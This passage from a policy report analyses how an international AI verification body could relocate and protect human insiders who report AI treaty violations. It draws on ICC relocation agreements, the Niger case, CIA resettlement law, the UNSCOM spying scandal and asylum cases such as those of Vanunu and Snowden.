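Even a well-funded protection unit would need a state to admit each family. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries to settle most of the terms in advance through relocation agreements with individual states. About two dozen states have signed one, but a signatory can refuse every witness the Court proposes, and some have never taken any. An AI verification body could reuse much of the text of these agreements, but it would need states to commit more firmly to admitting the people it proposes.

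### A duty to protect, a choice to admit

The agreements rest on the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the Court. Article 68(1) requires the Court to protect the safety and well-being of victims and witnesses. Article 43(6) assigns this work to the victims and witnesses unit described earlier. Article 93(1)(j) requires member states to comply with the Court's requests for help in protecting victims and witnesses. Rule 16(4) of the Court's procedural rules lets the Registrar negotiate relocation agreements.

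A state can normally refuse to take in a witness, even though Article 93 sounds as if it could oblige the state to do so. States comply with the article "under procedures of national law", and immigration law normally lets a government decide whom to admit. The ICC's *Cooperation agreements* (2023), a booklet that encourages states to sign, assures them that the final decision on each person will always be theirs.

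### How the model agreement works

The booklet contains a model agreement of thirteen articles, which each state can adapt to its own laws. The agreement applies to people whom the Court has already accepted into its protection program. The Registry sends the government a written request, called a referral, with the family's details and assessments of the threat and of their psychological and social situation. The family includes a spouse or partner and any dependants whom the Court considers part of the household. An adult child who lives independently would probably not qualify.

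The government can ask for more information, but the Registry may not hand over the witness's testimony or other confidential material. An AI body should keep this rule, because otherwise a receiving state could demand an engineer's technical secrets in exchange for a visa.

The government has two months to answer, or one month if the Registry thinks the family must move immediately. The model sets no penalty for missing either deadline, and it doesn't require the government to help a particular family until the government has accepted them.

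After that, the government must give the family a legal status similar to a refugee's and the same benefits. It must also provide housing, language and job training, medical care, access to work, and identity and travel papers if they need them. If the family needs physical protection, the government must take whatever measures it considers necessary, which may include its national witness protection program. A state without such a program can still sign, because distance alone protects some witnesses.

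The government may not return the family to a country where their lives or well-being would be at risk because of their nationality, religion, race or political conviction. It also may not return them to face measures that would cause "intolerable mental pressure". Neither ban applies if the family and the Registry consent in writing.

This clause would protect AI insiders less well than it protects witnesses. Its list of reasons resembles the one in refugee law, so it may not cover an engineer who faces prosecution for revealing secrets. The clause also relies on the Registry's own assessment of the danger, and an organisation that pays for a family's support has a financial reason to find that the danger has passed. An AI version should forbid returning people to a place where they would face serious harm because of the disclosure, and an independent expert should assess the risk.

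When the Registry concludes that a family no longer needs relocation, the government may end or continue its support. Either side can cancel the agreement with 180 days' notice, but families who have already moved keep their status and support. A government that finds it can't meet its obligations must consult the Registry and keep helping the family in the meantime. The two sides settle disputes by negotiation or by another method they both accept, so a judge can rule on a dispute only if the government agrees.

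### Who pays

The model agreement fixes only the cheapest part of the bill.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The family's journey to the receiving state | The Court |
| Later trips between the receiving state and the Court | The Court |
| Housing, training, health care and other support | The Court and the government decide separately |
| Relocation to a willing state that can't afford it | The Court can pay, from its Special Fund for Relocations |

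If a household costs $100,000 a year for five years and its flights cost $10,000, the International Criminal Court model settles only who pays for the flights, about 2 percent of the total. An AI verification body could instead promise every receiving state the same yearly payment per household. It would then not have to negotiate the amount with each state, although a state with high rents would ask for more.

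### Many signatures, few places

The Court's counts of its relocation agreements don't match. The booklet gives 22, the ICC's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2023) gives 26, and the 2024 edition gives 24. None of them explains the difference. On any of these counts, about a fifth of the Court's 125 member states have signed. The Court signed no new relocation agreements in the year to mid-September 2025, according to the ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025).

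In October 2024 the Registry complained that several signatories had not received any witnesses, and asked them to accept "even only one family per year". If 24 signatories did that, the Court could place 24 families a year without any new agreements. That is more than the 20 households in the AI program costed earlier.

States may find these agreements easy to sign because they commit to so little. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on cooperation* (2024) records that in November 2024 a Court official described the Court's cooperation agreements to member states as flexible frameworks for starting a discussion, without binding obligations. A foreign ministry can sign one to show support for the Court, but when a referral arrives, the interior ministry has to find the housing and take the blame if something goes wrong.

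The Court doesn't publish how many families it has moved abroad. By September 2025 it had protected or relocated 137 witnesses and victims, along with an estimated 616 dependants. These totals include people from earlier years and people it protected but did not relocate, so the number of families moved abroad is lower.

The Court estimated the number of dependants by multiplying 137 by its historical average of 4.5 dependants per witness. A typical household therefore has five or six people, more than many resettlement budgets assume. AI engineers may have fewer children than the Court's witnesses, but an engineer with a spouse, one child and two threatened parents would still need places for five.

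The ICC still needs help from states. It counted 75 requests to states from its Victims and Witnesses Section in the year to September 2025. Its earlier cooperation reports list 10 witness protection requests in 2023–24 and 38 in 2022–23, though it may have counted those differently.

### Ad hoc relocation

When no signatory will take a witness, the Court can negotiate an ad hoc relocation by sending a request about that one person to a state that has no agreement. The two sides discuss the state's concerns until it accepts or refuses. Several states have agreed to cooperate in this way. Some of these relocations are temporary and give the family somewhere safe to live while the Court looks for a permanent home.

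An ad hoc arrangement suits a government that is willing to help once but fears a standing commitment. However, the ICC reported in 2024 that its Registry was spending significant resources on ad hoc solutions. Staff have to find the right officials in each country, explain what the Court needs, and negotiate the family's legal status, papers and money. If the government refuses, they have to start again with another country.

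States took an average of 36 days to answer requests from the Registry's headquarters in 2023–24, excluding unanswered requests. Suppose an AI body trying to relocate a family waits that long for each reply, and one state in four says yes. If it asks one state at a time, it will contact four states and wait 144 days on average. If it asks four at once, it has a 68 percent chance of finding a home within 36 days, but four governments will know the family is looking for one.

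The body could begin with an anonymous description of the family's size, languages and medical needs. This would hide the identity of a technician whom nobody has missed yet, but not that of a well-known researcher whose disappearance was already in the news.

### The agreement that Niger broke

Niger accepted eight named people under a signed agreement with the United Nations, and ordered them out about three weeks after they arrived.

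The men were Rwandans tried by the UN's tribunal for the 1994 genocide. It had acquitted four, and the other four had served their sentences, according to BSS/AFP (2022). They refused to go back to Rwanda, and for years no other country took them. One of them, André Ntagerura, was still in Tanzania, where the tribunal had sat, 17 years after his acquittal in 2004.

Niger and the UN signed the *Agreement between the Government of the Republic of Niger and the United Nations* (2021) on 15 November 2021, and it took effect the same day. According to *Bitter Christmas in Niger for the international justice stateless*, the men had three days to sign statements that they were moving voluntarily. They moved on 5 December, according to a ruling by the tribunal's successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT (2022)).

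Later rulings show much of what the agreement promised. The men were to live in Niger with identity papers, freedom of movement and a chance to find ways of supporting themselves. The UN gave them money meant to last their first year.

In late December Niger gave the men seven days to leave. It cited diplomatic reasons, according to The EastAfrican's *Niger, UN bicker over Rwandan ex-genocide detainees* (2022). Club of Mozambique reported that Niger acted because the Rwandan government was concerned about the men's presence. Niger also confiscated their papers and restricted their movements.

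The UN had few remedies. A judge of the Mechanism ordered Niger to suspend the expulsion, and the Mechanism's president asked the Security Council to press Niger to honor the agreement (IRMCT, *Letter dated 19 January 2022 from the President*, 2022). In February the judge found that Niger had committed a "flagrant violation" of the agreement and ordered the Mechanism to bring the men back to Tanzania, which it didn't do. According to Turner's *The United Nations legacy of international criminal justice* (2026), Niger didn't deport the men but put them under house arrest.

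The judge later concluded that the courts had done all they could and that the solution lay mainly in diplomacy. The Security Council has called on all states to help, but this has not produced a new home.

Turner, a Montreal lawyer who is highly critical of the UN's conduct, calculates that its officials contacted 45 or 46 governments and held two or three meetings in four years. Meanwhile, the men spent their living allowance on lawyers to defend their rights in Niger's courts. A judge ordered the Mechanism to pay each man another $10,000 because Niger had not fully carried out the agreement and the men had not had the promised chance to support themselves.

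Rwanda's opposition made the search harder. In 2023 the Mechanism's registrar reported that diplomats thought African countries were unlikely to accept the men without Rwanda's tacit approval. When another state seemed ready to make an offer in 2024, Rwandan officials and others publicly described the prospective offer as an attempt to disrupt Rwanda's security.

The registrar had filed 17 progress reports by November 2025 (IRMCT 2025). That month a judge decided that the men had not shown that they couldn't go to Rwanda, and called their fears "very general and speculative". The men had argued that Rwanda regards them as enemies of the state and that its assurances are worthless. The judge gave them one more year of financial support, until 31 December 2026.

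The Mechanism's president, Gatti Santana (2026), reported in *Letter dated 18 May 2026 from the President* that their situation was still unresolved. Three of the eight have died. The Mechanism has also proposed cutting its staff by almost nine-tenths by July 2028, which would leave fewer people to look for a home for the others.

### Witnesses, defendants and AI insiders

States have more reason to refuse former defendants than witnesses. Voters may think an acquitted defendant is guilty, and a government gains little by helping one. The ICC has about two dozen agreements on relocating witnesses, but by November 2024 only two states had signed agreements to take people it releases.

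The Court had the same difficulty with Maxime Mokom, a suspect from the Central African Republic. In March 2023 judges found him eligible for release before trial, but none of the many European states the Court had asked would take him, so he stayed in detention. The ICC reported that governments cited security concerns, his lack of family or other ties to their countries, and gaps in their laws. Prosecutors dropped the charges seven months later.

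Rwanda was the only country that agreed to take in Félicien Kabuga after the Mechanism indefinitely halted his genocide trial. Judges found him unfit to fly there, and he died in UN custody in May 2026.

The Niger case probably makes relocation look harder than it would be for an AI insider, who would have useful skills and no criminal trial behind them. But the insider would share one serious problem with the eight men, a government that actively discourages other states from helping. China or the United States could put far more pressure on a receiving state than a small country like Rwanda could.

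### Redesigning the agreement for AI insiders

The most important change would be for states to agree in advance to accept households, up to a yearly quota like the one suggested earlier for the AI treaty. A state could then turn a household away only on specified security grounds. Ten states with two places each could take 20 households a year. The quota should count households rather than people, because a quota of five people would be too small for the Court's average family.

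A government might refuse to sign an agreement because its ministers would have to answer for people they hadn't chosen. If a relocated person turned out to be a planted informant, the opposition would ask why an international body was picking the country's immigrants. The agreement could therefore let a state reject one household for each one it accepts, without giving detailed reasons. The body would sometimes have to refer four households to fill two places, but the state could not reject everyone.

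The deadline should also be much shorter. The agreement could use the 72-hour limit for temporary entry suggested earlier and treat a state's failure to reply in that time as consent. The state would keep an official on call who can issue visas at night and on weekends.

Security services would object that they can't investigate a foreigner in three days. In some countries, a state's silence also couldn't count as approval, because the law requires an official to approve each visa. The state could deal with both problems by authorising a few short-stay emergency visas in advance and doing its full checks after the family arrived. The body could give the state more time to prepare by sending an anonymous description of the family when the insider first asked for help.

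One or two transit states could take families at short notice for up to six months while the body finished vetting them and the permanent receiving state prepared their housing. This would be a standing version of the temporary relocations the Court already arranges. It would help most when a family has to leave before anyone can check its story.

A transit state would worry that no other country would take the family permanently. Other governments have less reason to act quickly once people are safe, as the protected witnesses who applied for asylum in the Netherlands found. The transit state would also be the first country that the home state could punish. The agreement could name the permanent receiving state before the family travels, and require that state to pay the transit state's costs, plus a surcharge, for each month it is late in taking the family.

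Each family also needs backup states, both in the days before departure and in later years, when a new government might want the family gone. If three states each had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping their promise, the chance that at least one would keep it would be 99 percent. But the home state would put pressure on all three. If that pressure made all of them refuse in one case out of ten, the chance would fall to 89 percent, and adding more states vulnerable to the same pressure could not raise it above 90 percent. The body should therefore choose backups with different allies and trading partners.

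A state might not want to be a backup because it would receive families it couldn't plan for, just after another government had decided they were too much trouble. Counting each reserved place toward the state's quota would limit the burden, but the body would then need more signatories to move the same number of families.

The last change is to keep secret which states have signed relocation agreements. The Court never reveals this, though a state may announce its own agreement. An AI body should do the same, because the home state can't easily pressure a government that it doesn't know has signed. In Niger's case, the Mechanism's president praised the agreement before the Security Council eight days after the men arrived, and Niger ordered them out later that month. The speech may not have caused the expulsion, since Rwanda could have learned of the move anyway, but it ended any chance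 of keeping the move secret.

Some governments couldn't sign a secret agreement. Many constitutions require parliament to approve certain treaties, and the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. A state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice or any other UN organ. An informal arrangement would be easier to hide, but a government could break it more easily. A government might also consider an open commitment safer than a secret one that a rival's spies could reveal.

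Keeping the signatories secret also means that insiders can't judge a promise, because they don't know which state made it, and that states that accept nobody escape public criticism. The body could publish how many states have signed, how many families they have taken and how many signatories have taken none, without naming any states. If the number of families is small, it should delay the figures so that nobody can detect a new arrival from them.

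The experience of the men in Niger suggests that the agreement also needs a remedy for families whose receiving state later decides to stop hosting them. The state should issue a residence permit on arrival that the family can defend in the state's courts, and the body should pay for a lawyer separately from the living allowance. The agreement should also require the state to let the family stay until another country has admitted them. An arbitrator could rule on disputes within two weeks, but many governments would refuse to let an outsider decide who may live on their territory.

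The body could instead use money as an incentive. If it paid a receiving state $100,000 a year for each household, it could hold back a fifth of each payment and hand over the withheld $100,000 after five years if the family was still safe there. A state might reject these terms because it would have to cover the shortfall until then. The sum might stop a finance ministry from ending the arrangement to save money, but it would not persuade a government to defy China or the United States. The family would therefore still need a backup state ready to take them.

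## Using national intelligence resettlement programs

Intelligence services in a few countries already bring out foreigners who have spied for them and face punishment at home, and give them homes, money and often new names. A verification body could ask one of these services to take an insider. The service would probably keep the insider's family safer than the body could, but it would want to question the insider for its own purposes, and the home state could more easily call the insider a spy.

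### The American power to admit 100 people a year

At the end of the Second World War, American intelligence officers had no quick legal way to bring their foreign agents to the United States. Zsolt Aradi, a Hungarian who had worked for them in Italy, was 202nd in the queue for Hungarian immigrants in late 1946. He did not leave for America until spring 1948, according to the CIA's *Essential to the Furtherance of the National Intelligence Mission* (2007), a declassified draft chapter of the agency's own history. Some officers had promised agents entry anyway. A 1946 staff memorandum warned that no official could guarantee it, and that such promises had caused "serious embarrassment for the organization".

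Congress created a faster route in Section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It lets the CIA director, the Attorney General and the commissioner of immigration jointly admit a particular foreigner and their immediate family as permanent residents, even if ordinary immigration law would bar them. The commissioner's office closed in 2003, and the Department of Homeland Security took over its work. The officials must find that admitting the person would serve national security or is essential to the country's intelligence work.

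The family has permanent residence from the first day, which is a better legal status than most relocation agreements offer. But section 7 sets no deadline, so the officials can act within days or not at all.

The CIA's resettlement program can admit at most 100 people a year, including relatives. Twenty AI insiders would need 80 places if their households averaged four people, or 110 if they matched the International Criminal Court's average household size. The CIA has probably never reached the limit, according to The Washington Times (2021), so it might have places to spare. But it has used the program sparingly, and brought in only two people in 1949 and 1950. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had assured the Attorney General that the power to admit people was "purely for the fulfillment of urgent operational needs". A CIA memorandum to congressional staff (1949) also distinguished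 this power from humanitarian immigration.

An engineer who had reported a rival's secret AI project to an international body could probably meet the national security test. The three officials would be less willing to approve someone who had exposed an American ally's project, and their power would not help an American insider.

Another US law, 50 USC 47c, might be a better model. It covers foreigners who earn a reward for information about illegal nuclear weapons or material. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the intelligence director can jointly admit them and their immediate families, with no annual limit. If Congress passed a similar law for AI violations, an engineer could enter as an informant about a treaty breach instead of as a contributor to the intelligence mission. The intelligence director could still veto the admission.

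### What an intelligence service can do for a family

Joseph Augustyn ran the CIA's resettlement center from 1999 to 2001 and described its work in The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Business of Exfiltrating Spies*. Officers first debrief new arrivals, then give most of them new identities, teach some of them English, and provide a house and a stipend. The CIA decides case by case whether a mother-in-law who lives with the family can come too. The center had several hundred open cases. The US Marshals can expel people from their witness protection program for breaking the rules, but Augustyn said the CIA takes defectors "for life".

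Augustyn told The Washington Times that all of the Chinese defectors the center handled had agreed to change their names, and that China's intelligence agencies had not reached any of them. This is encouraging for insiders from a Chinese AI project, but Augustyn had left the CIA in 2004 and, as a former manager of the program, has reasons to speak well of it.

Augustyn also described cases that went wrong. Aleksandr Poteyev, a Russian intelligence colonel, bought a Florida fishing license in his real name, and Russian agents nearly found him. Another colonel, Alexander Zaporozhsky, ignored CIA warnings in 2001 and returned to Moscow for a reunion. The Russians arrested him at the airport, and a court sentenced him to 18 years. A protection unit run by an AI verification body would have the same trouble with homesick or careless people.

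Intelligence services also have long experience getting people across borders, but they can't always bring the family. In 1985 British intelligence smuggled Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, into Finland in the boot of a car. His wife and daughters had to stay in the Soviet Union until 1991. Governments other than the United States publish little about who approves such cases or how many people they admit, so the verification body would have to learn each program's rules in private talks.

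### How a referral might work

No public procedure exists for transferring an insider from an international inspectorate to an intelligence service, but American law and past practice suggest what such a procedure would involve.

The body should first interview the insider alone and explain which service it has in mind. Some people will refuse, since an engineer who is willing to report a treaty violation may not be willing to deal with the CIA. The body should not refer anyone without their consent. Its staff also should not promise admission, because doing so would repeat the mistake described in the 1946 memorandum.

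The first message could be anonymous, as in an ad hoc relocation, but the service will want to know what the person can tell it. In 1947 American intelligence wanted only defectors of high intelligence value, and its officers in Germany later complained that low-level ones were more trouble than their information was worth. A CIA committee then defined a defector as someone of special interest to the government because they had valuable information, could help with operations, or had defected in a way useful for psychological warfare.

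A data center technician who has already told the body everything they know might fail all three tests, while a chip designer might pass easily for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The third test is also dangerous, because a government that wants publicity from a defection could expose someone who wants to stay hidden.

If the service is interested, the body would hand over names, photographs, copies of papers and its assessment of the threat. It should withhold the insider's testimony, as the International Criminal Court does when it refers witnesses to states. The service would probably insist on its own interview before admission. The body could ask the service to cover only identity and security in that interview, and to leave technical questions until the family is safe. In the American case, the three officials would then decide, and the body would have no vote.

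After arrival, the intelligence service would want a full debriefing. It would ask about the reported violation, but also about military projects, the insider's colleagues and which of them might be open to recruitment. The verification body can ask for limits on the questioning, but its staff won't be present every day to check that the service respects them.

The service might also prefer the insider to stay where they are. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a former diplomat and his wife alleged that they had told the CIA they wanted to defect, and that officers persuaded them to stay at their posts and spy first in return for a promise of "financial and personal security for life". The government neither confirmed nor denied this. A verification body should refer people only for immediate departure and withdraw the referral if the service asks the insider to do more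 work first. An insider could still accept such an offer privately, but the body should have no part in it.

If the service refuses, the body cannot appeal under section 7. It could try another service, or a state that has signed a relocation agreement. Meanwhile, it should delay any inspection that would suggest who the insider is. The first service may already know the insider's name and could later try to recruit them as a spy. The body could require the service to promise in writing not to do this, but it could not check whether the service complied.

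### The price of the service's help

Once the family is in a safe house, the intelligence service controls who can talk to the insider. It can tell the verification body that the insider is unwell, unwilling or in too much danger to meet. German intelligence similarly kept American interviewers away from Curveball, so the Americans relied on summaries.

The service can also influence what the insider says without asking them to lie. Interviewers show more interest in some answers than in others, and an insider who depends on them for rent has a reason to give more of the answers that interest them. Officers may then pass on only the parts that suit their government, or remove details to protect another source. The body would receive an accurate but incomplete account and wouldn't know what was missing.

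The home state will probably accuse the insider of spying either way, but a referral gives it evidence. Under section 7, American officials may have formally found that admitting the insider to the United States was essential to the intelligence mission. The accusation could also have legal consequences, because the narrower immunity suggested earlier would not cover an engineer who described military plans to the CIA. Insiders should hear this before they agree to a referral, and a lawyer should advise them on which questions they can safely answer.

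Few states have intelligence services that can resettle insiders, and the most capable ones belong to the powers that an AI agreement would need to restrain. If the United States resettled an engineer who had accused China, it would be housing the main witness while sitting on the council that judged the accusation. An American insider would have a worse problem, because the services most able to resist American pressure are those of Russia and China, and moving to either country would make almost any report look like treason.

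Intelligence services might also be tempted to use an AI body with good relocation agreements to get rid of exposed spies. In the late 1940s, American officers in Germany passed off some former agents as ordinary refugees so that the International Refugee Organization (IRO) would resettle them. One officer explained that if a man had been of reasonable value but had not earned a place in America, "you can dump him in the IRO". If the AI body accepted an exposed spy, the home state's claim that insiders were foreign agents would be partly true.

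### How American spying damaged the UN inspectorate in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991, depended on governments for equipment and expertise. By the mid-1990s Iraqi security units were moving weapons documents and materials to keep them from inspectors, who wanted to listen to the units' radios. According to TIME, the inspector Scott Ritter persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks. The British helped decipher the recordings.

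The United States later took a larger part in the eavesdropping. The same Iraqi units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were useful for more than disarmament. American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to its work and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that the information had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials described the extra intelligence as a byproduct of helping the inspectors.

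UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, but the United States hid another from them. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) described it that March. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and from March 1996 it sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. American officials had recognized that discovery could discredit international arms control, but they accepted the risk because they thought discovery was unlikely.

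Gellman relied on anonymous officials and documents. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. His successor, Richard Butler, privately said that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed.

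Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had evidence. Arms Control Today wrote that the January and February reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel still wanted intrusive inspections, but recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

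The scandal made UNSCOM much harder to defend and gave Iraq an argument for keeping inspectors out, but it wasn't the only cause. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998, months before the first reports, and Butler already had critics on the Security Council.

A resettlement service could gain from an AI inspectorate in the same way. The inspectorate would ask the service to help one person, and the service would keep whatever else it learned while doing so. If a newspaper later reported that relocated engineers had told the CIA about targets inside Chinese data centers, China could refuse to send any more employees to private interviews. Insiders who had never wanted anything to do with an intelligence service would then lose their chance to report too.

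### Why the body might accept help anyway

Inspectorates have long used national intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments' intelligence agencies rather than its own work. In February 1993, it showed its board American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. In Iraq, the inspectors' success had "always depended on intelligence", such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

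This defence works better for receiving intelligence than for handing over people. Inspectors can check a photograph from a government and decide whether to visit the site, and the government learns little from them. If they hand over an engineer, the government gains a source that the inspectors no longer control.

The stronger reason to accept help from national resettlement programs is that some insiders would otherwise die or go to prison. The body could build its own service for smuggling people out, but Baker and colleagues warn that authorising an international agency to conduct espionage would expose states to new intelligence risks. States that already fear the inspectors would have another reason to keep them out.

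In the earlier model of an insider's decision, a relocated life counts as a loss of 20 and capture as a loss of 1,000. If the insider has already talked, and the body's own arrangements offer an 80 percent chance of escape while an intelligence service offers 95 percent, choosing the service reduces the expected loss from 216 to 69. The difference of 147 is about seven times the loss from exile, so the insider would turn the service down only if they had a very strong dread of being called a spy.

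That calculation leaves out the harm to the verification body and to later insiders. The body could limit this harm by using intelligence services only when it has no other safe way to get a family out, or when the home state is likely to hunt them abroad. A technician who hasn't drawn attention and can leave on an ordinary holiday should instead go to a state with a relocation agreement.

### Would safeguards work?

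In a joint first interview, the body's staff and the service's officers would question the insider together, so the body would hear the answers directly and could ask follow-up questions. But the service would learn from the body's questions what the body suspected, and the insider might hold back in front of a foreign intelligence officer. The service could also interview the insider privately the next day. A joint interview is therefore useful mainly as a second step, after the body has talked to the insider alone.

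The body should record that private conversation and seal the recording before the service meets the insider. It could give several member states a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the recording. If the insider first described 2,000 chips and after six months with the CIA described 20,000, the body could show that the story had changed. It couldn't show which number was right, because people remember more once they feel safe. Sending a fingerprint only after an interview would reveal that somebody had talked, so the body should send one every week, using a meaningless file when it has no interview to protect.

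If the insider had only half an hour with an inspector inside the home state, the recording will contain little detail. In that case the body should ask for several days alone with the insider, in a third country, before the service begins its debriefing. The service may be more likely to agree if it badly wants the insider than if it is doing the body a favour.

A choice among several national programs would give the body and the insider some bargaining power. The body could refuse to send anyone else to a service that had blocked its access to an earlier insider. Allied services share a lot of intelligence, though, so the United States might still see the debriefing of an insider who resettled in Britain. Services would also compete for chip designers and pass over technicians. The body could offset this by asking each service to reserve a few places a year for people who have little useful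 information.

A written promise to the insider should cover what support they will receive and for how long, which questions they may decline, and how they can reach the body. The body should keep the only copy until the family is safe, because the insider could be convicted if a search found it. The promise could also include a monthly call from the insider to the body. If the insider missed two calls in a row, the body would ask to see them in person.

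Courts may refuse to enforce a secret promise of this kind because a trial would reveal the secret relationship behind it. The Does sued over such a promise. They said the CIA had cut John Doe's stipend as his salary rose and, with his agreement, ended it while he was working. He lost his job in 1997 and couldn't find another, partly because the CIA restricted the work he could do. The agency allegedly replied that it had no funds, and later that the couple's past benefits were "adequate for the services rendered". The director and a panel of former CIA officials rejected their appeals. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case without deciding whether any of this was true. It also noted that nothing in section 7 obliges the CIA to support the people it admits, so Augustyn's "for life" describes a policy, not a legal duty.

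The verification body could therefore add its own promise to the service's. If the service stopped paying, the body would provide a basic income, and an independent arbitrator could hear the insider's complaint in private. This guarantee would need to last much longer than the five years of support assumed in the earlier budget, since the Does' alleged trouble began years after they arrived. Before referring anyone, the body could also ask the receiving state to pass a law letting courts enforce some of these promises. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in *Tenet v. Doe* that Congress could do this for some promises to spies, with procedures to protect secrets.

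None of these safeguards would have stopped the hidden antennas in Iraq, because the Americans who installed them were working on UNSCOM's own equipment. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had also told UNSCOM's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere. An AI body should keep its contacts with a resettlement service away from its inspections. The official who handles referrals to a service shouldn't be a national of that service's country, and the service shouldn't supply the body's phones, computers or interpreters.

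## Which states would accept insiders from a rival power

A government first has to decide that admitting an insider is worth the trouble, whether a protection unit or an intelligence service will look after them. Governments on bad terms with the home state have volunteered most readily. Many others have found a procedural reason to refuse, and money or favours have often secured places in countries where a family would not be very safe.

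### What a receiving state gains and risks

An insider brings the host government information about a rival's AI program and sometimes rare skills. Admitting one may also make the government look principled to its voters and to other members of the agreement. A technician who has already told the inspectors everything offers only this benefit to its reputation.

The home state's response is harder to predict. It can demand extradition, restrict trade or arrest the receiving state's citizens. China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Nobel committee gave its 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, although the Norwegian government doesn't choose the winners. A country that sells the home state $10 billion of goods a year would lose $100 million if those sales fell by 1 percent. That amount would support 1,000 relocated households for a year at $100,000 each,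 so paying a family's living costs wouldn't come close to compensating a government for a trade dispute.

The vetting may also miss a planted informant, who would then live in the receiving state with a residence permit. The home state may send someone to kill a genuine insider.

Maxim Kuzminov, a Russian pilot, flew his military helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023. Ukraine paid him $500,000, and he went to live in Spain under another name, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Spain accuses Russia of gunning down defector*. In February 2024 someone shot him dead in an underground garage in Villajoyosa. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Spanish intelligence sources were certain Russian agencies were involved. It also reported that he had not been under Spanish government protection.

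Investigators of Maxim Kuzminov's murder found bullet casings of a type common in the former Soviet bloc, a burnt-out car and a few vague witnesses, according to *Maxim Kuzminov, the Russian deserter who failed to keep a low profile* (López-Fonseca, 2026). They never identified the killer or whoever ordered the murder, and a Spanish court provisionally closed the case, according to *Spanish court closes probe into Russian defector's murder for lack of suspects* (Pinedo, 2025). The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service said Kuzminov had become a "moral corpse" when he planned his defection.

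Spain therefore had nobody to charge for a murder on its soil. It had apparently gained little from Kuzminov's presence, since he had defected to Ukraine. An AI engineer would probably be less of a target than a wartime pilot whom Moscow accused of killing his crew, though Kuzminov said they had panicked and fled. But a government considering whether to accept an insider would remember the case and want to know in advance who was coming and who would pay for the police.

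### Norway and the nuclear whistleblower

The closest precedent for an AI insider is Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper in 1986 about Israel's secret nuclear weapons program. Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where other agents kidnapped him. Israel did not seize him in Britain, to avoid a confrontation with Margaret Thatcher's government. An insider may therefore be safer in a country whose goodwill the home state needs, but that country also has more to lose by admitting them.

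Israel released Vanunu in April 2004 after 18 years in prison but barred him from leaving the country, and he asked Norway for asylum. Norway and Sweden both refused because he had not applied on their soil, according to the Associated Press' *Norway rejects Vanunu's asylum request*. He could not have done so unless Israel let him leave.

The rule probably wasn't the main obstacle. The Associated Press reported that Erna Solberg, the minister responsible, attributed the decision to foreign policy considerations. According to AFP's *Israeli nuclear whistleblower still wants asylum in Norway* (2008), Norwegian media later reported that Vanunu met all the conditions for asylum and that Solberg turned him down to avoid offending Israel and the United States. She reportedly overruled the immigration authority.

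He applied again in 2008, when the opposing parties governed Norway. The new minister also said that asylum was only for people in Norway, The Irish Times reported in *Israeli dissident seeks Norway asylum*. An Israeli diplomat had warned that granting him asylum would interfere in Israel's internal affairs.

In 2017, with Solberg now prime minister, Norway approved his entry after all, because he had married a Norwegian. An immigration official said the agency had reviewed the request "in the usual manner", according to The Local's *Norway agrees to host Israeli nuclear whistleblower* (2017). Granting a family permit doesn't imply criticism of the home state, so officials could approve it without a minister having to defend the decision. The approval also carried little diplomatic risk by then, since the secrets were three decades old and Israel still controlled whether he could leave.

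Some insiders will have a relative abroad or a university willing to hire them, as the rector in Tromsø, in northern Norway, was willing to hire Vanunu. A verification body could use these ties to seek ordinary family or work visas, which would attract less attention than asylum and give the home state less to protest about. They would also protect the insider less, because work visas expire and depend on an employer.

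Ministers have a better legal answer to such protests than the one Norway's ministers gave. In an instruction on security cases, the Norwegian government (2014) explained that a case raises foreign policy considerations if it could provoke another state to react, and noted that granting asylum is not an unfriendly act under international law. An AI agreement would strengthen that defence, because the receiving state could reply that the home state had itself accepted the duty to protect insiders.

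### The 21 states that Edward Snowden asked

Snowden's asylum requests in the summer of 2013 show how various kinds of governments responded to the same person at the same time. Williams recorded each state's answer in *Edward Snowden's asylum requests*, a little over a month after Snowden landed in Moscow.

| Answer | States |
|---|---|
| Offered asylum | Venezuela, Bolivia, and Nicaragua "if the circumstances permit it" |
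| Let him in while it considered his claim | Russia |
| Would consider a claim if he reached its territory or an embassy | Ecuador |
| Said he had to apply on its territory | Austria, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Switzerland |
| Refused | France, Germany, India, Italy, Poland |
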